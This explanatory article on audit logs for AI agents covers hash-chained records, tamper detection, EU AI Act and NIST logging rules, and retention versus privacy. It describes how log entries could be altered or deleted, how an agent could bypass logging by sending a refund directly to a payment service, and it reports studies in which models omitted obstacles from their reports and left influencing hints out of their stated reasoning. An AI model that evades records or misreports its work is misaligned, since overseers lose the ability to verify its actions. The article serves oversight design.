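| Operation and parameters | Decision | Refund 80.00 dollars on order 5512 to the card ending in 4417 | Exact action |
| Idempotency key | Decision | complaint-903 | Exact action |
| Facts checked | Decision | At 15:00:00 the order database showed a payment of 250 dollars from this card and no refund | Preconditions |
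| Permission | Decision | Refunds of up to 200 dollars, until 17:00 | Preconditions |
| Policy and outcome | Decision | Refund policy, version 12: allow | Preconditions |
| Recovery owner | Decision | The payments manager on duty, by name | Recovery owner |
| Result | Result | 80.00 dollars sent, with the payment service's reference number | Exact action |
| Repair status | Result | No repair needed | Recovery owner |
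| Recorder's signature | Both | The enforcement point's own key | None, but it shows who made the entry |
| Previous hash | Both | A fingerprint of the entry before | None, but it helps to reveal changes |

None of the three drafts has a field for the recovery owner. IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) cites a list of minimum fields that includes "remediation or revocation events and their cause", so a log that follows it would record that a repair happened, but not who should have made a repair that never took place. The sample action in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft names a calendar service and the operation `create_event` but not the date or the guests, so it doesn't specify the exact action either. They describe their samples as placeholders, so a final format could still add these details.

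### Three linked entries

In Sharif's format, each entry contains a hash of the one before:

previous hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1 in standard form)

Here are three shortened entries, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:00:00, allow a refund of 80 dollars to card 4417 | None | `a41f` |
| 2 | 15:00:02, payment service confirms 80 dollars | `a41f` | `9c07` |
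| 3 | 15:05:00, refuse a refund of 300 dollars | `9c07` | `52be` |

Suppose an employee later changes the card number in entry 1. The hash of that entry might become `d2b8`, but entry 2 still contains `a41f`, so a program that recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. To hide the change, the employee has to replace the hash stored in entry 2, which changes entry 2's own hash, so entry 3 has to be changed too.

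An employee who controls the whole log can do this in a moment, and the new chain will pass every check if the entries aren't signed. The same employee could delete entry 3 without breaking the chain, because no later entry depends on it. Someone outside the shop who already has the hash `52be` can detect either change. Sharif therefore recommends storing a closing hash for each session in a separate system. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records in an append-only log, which another organisation can run. Signatures also help if the employee can't use the signing key.

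Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent finds a token and sends a refund straight to the payment service, the shop's hash chain still passes verification, but the refund isn't in it. To find the refund, an auditor would have to compare the log with the payment service's list of payments. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that even this comparison fails if the outside service refuses to keep records, or if everyone involved colludes.

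The chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. For example, if a colleague refunded the coffee machine by phone and the database doesn't show it yet, the enforcement point will record that there was no earlier refund. The sample record therefore includes where each fact came from and when the program checked it.

### What an agent's own account is worth

Sharif lets agents without an independently verified identity write their own logs, but warns that these agents could omit or alter entries without outsiders noticing. For other agents, Sharif recommends a separate recorder with its own key. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the record store kept separate from the agent, because an agent's records of itself may help its operators but can't settle a dispute with a third party.

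An agent can leave things out of its report without being malicious. At the shop, it might report a finished refund without mentioning that it couldn't open the order. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

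An agent's explanation of why it acted is even harder to check. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and answering quiz questions is very different from operating a payment system. Still, the researchers could establish what had influenced an answer by comparing responses with and without the hint. Investigators usually can't do this after an incident, and they had no such comparison for the PocketOS agent's written explanation.

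Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning. An auditor can use the hash to check that nobody rewrote the reasoning later, but not that the reasoning explains the action. The auditor can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but should rely on the request, the decision and the result as evidence. For the same reason, the receipts in Zhu and Wang's system for subgoals come from outside the model.

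### The EU's logging rules and NIST's plans

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

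According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Sharif's draft of 19 August still has the old date, so it would mislead a company that used it to plan for compliance.

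The shop's refund agent and a coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably aren't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens job applicants would be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't prescribe anything as specific as the fields European trading firms use to identify the person or algorithm behind a trade.

In the United States, NIST is working on voluntary guidance for companies. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to link those actions to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*,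 they include an identity for each agent that can be traced to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to demonstrate how to apply them with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. In November the demonstration project was still at the planning stage, according to the programme for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Companies deploying agents now will have to choose their own log fields.

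### How much to keep

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, and each call produces two 64-kilobyte entries, the largest Sharif recommends. Six months of records would take about 230 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Storage is therefore rarely a good reason to leave out the amount of a refund. Reading the entries is a bigger problem, and programs have to do most of the reading by checking entries against rules.

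Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less data. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that conversations with agents often contain personal data and business secrets, and that a shared task identifier lets companies follow a customer from one service to another. They suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and storing the text elsewhere. When a request leaves the company, an opaque code could replace the list of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed records and data protection law but don't resolve it.

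Sharif goes furthest and forbids logging raw inputs and outputs, including a tool's parameters. An auditor who receives the hash of a refund request can confirm the amount and card if the shop supplies them, but can't read them from the hash. If the shop has lost the originals, the auditor knows only that the agent requested something. As with Maria's checkout, someone who knows the other details could guess the amount by trying each one, since there are only 20,000 possible amounts up to 200 dollars.

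Customers may also be entitled to have their data erased. Sharif would replace the entry with a marker that keeps the old hash, so that programs accept the break in the chain. A dishonest employee could use these markers to remove awkward entries, so the shop should require a second person to approve each marker.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the fields in the sample record readable for every consequential action, and to store customers' messages and documents separately, with stricter access and earlier deletion. A short entry is usually enough for routine steps, but the log should show which customer records an agent read, even if it doesn't copy their contents. In Nian and colleagues' example, an investigator who knows only that the agent sent an email can't tell where the disclosed information came from.
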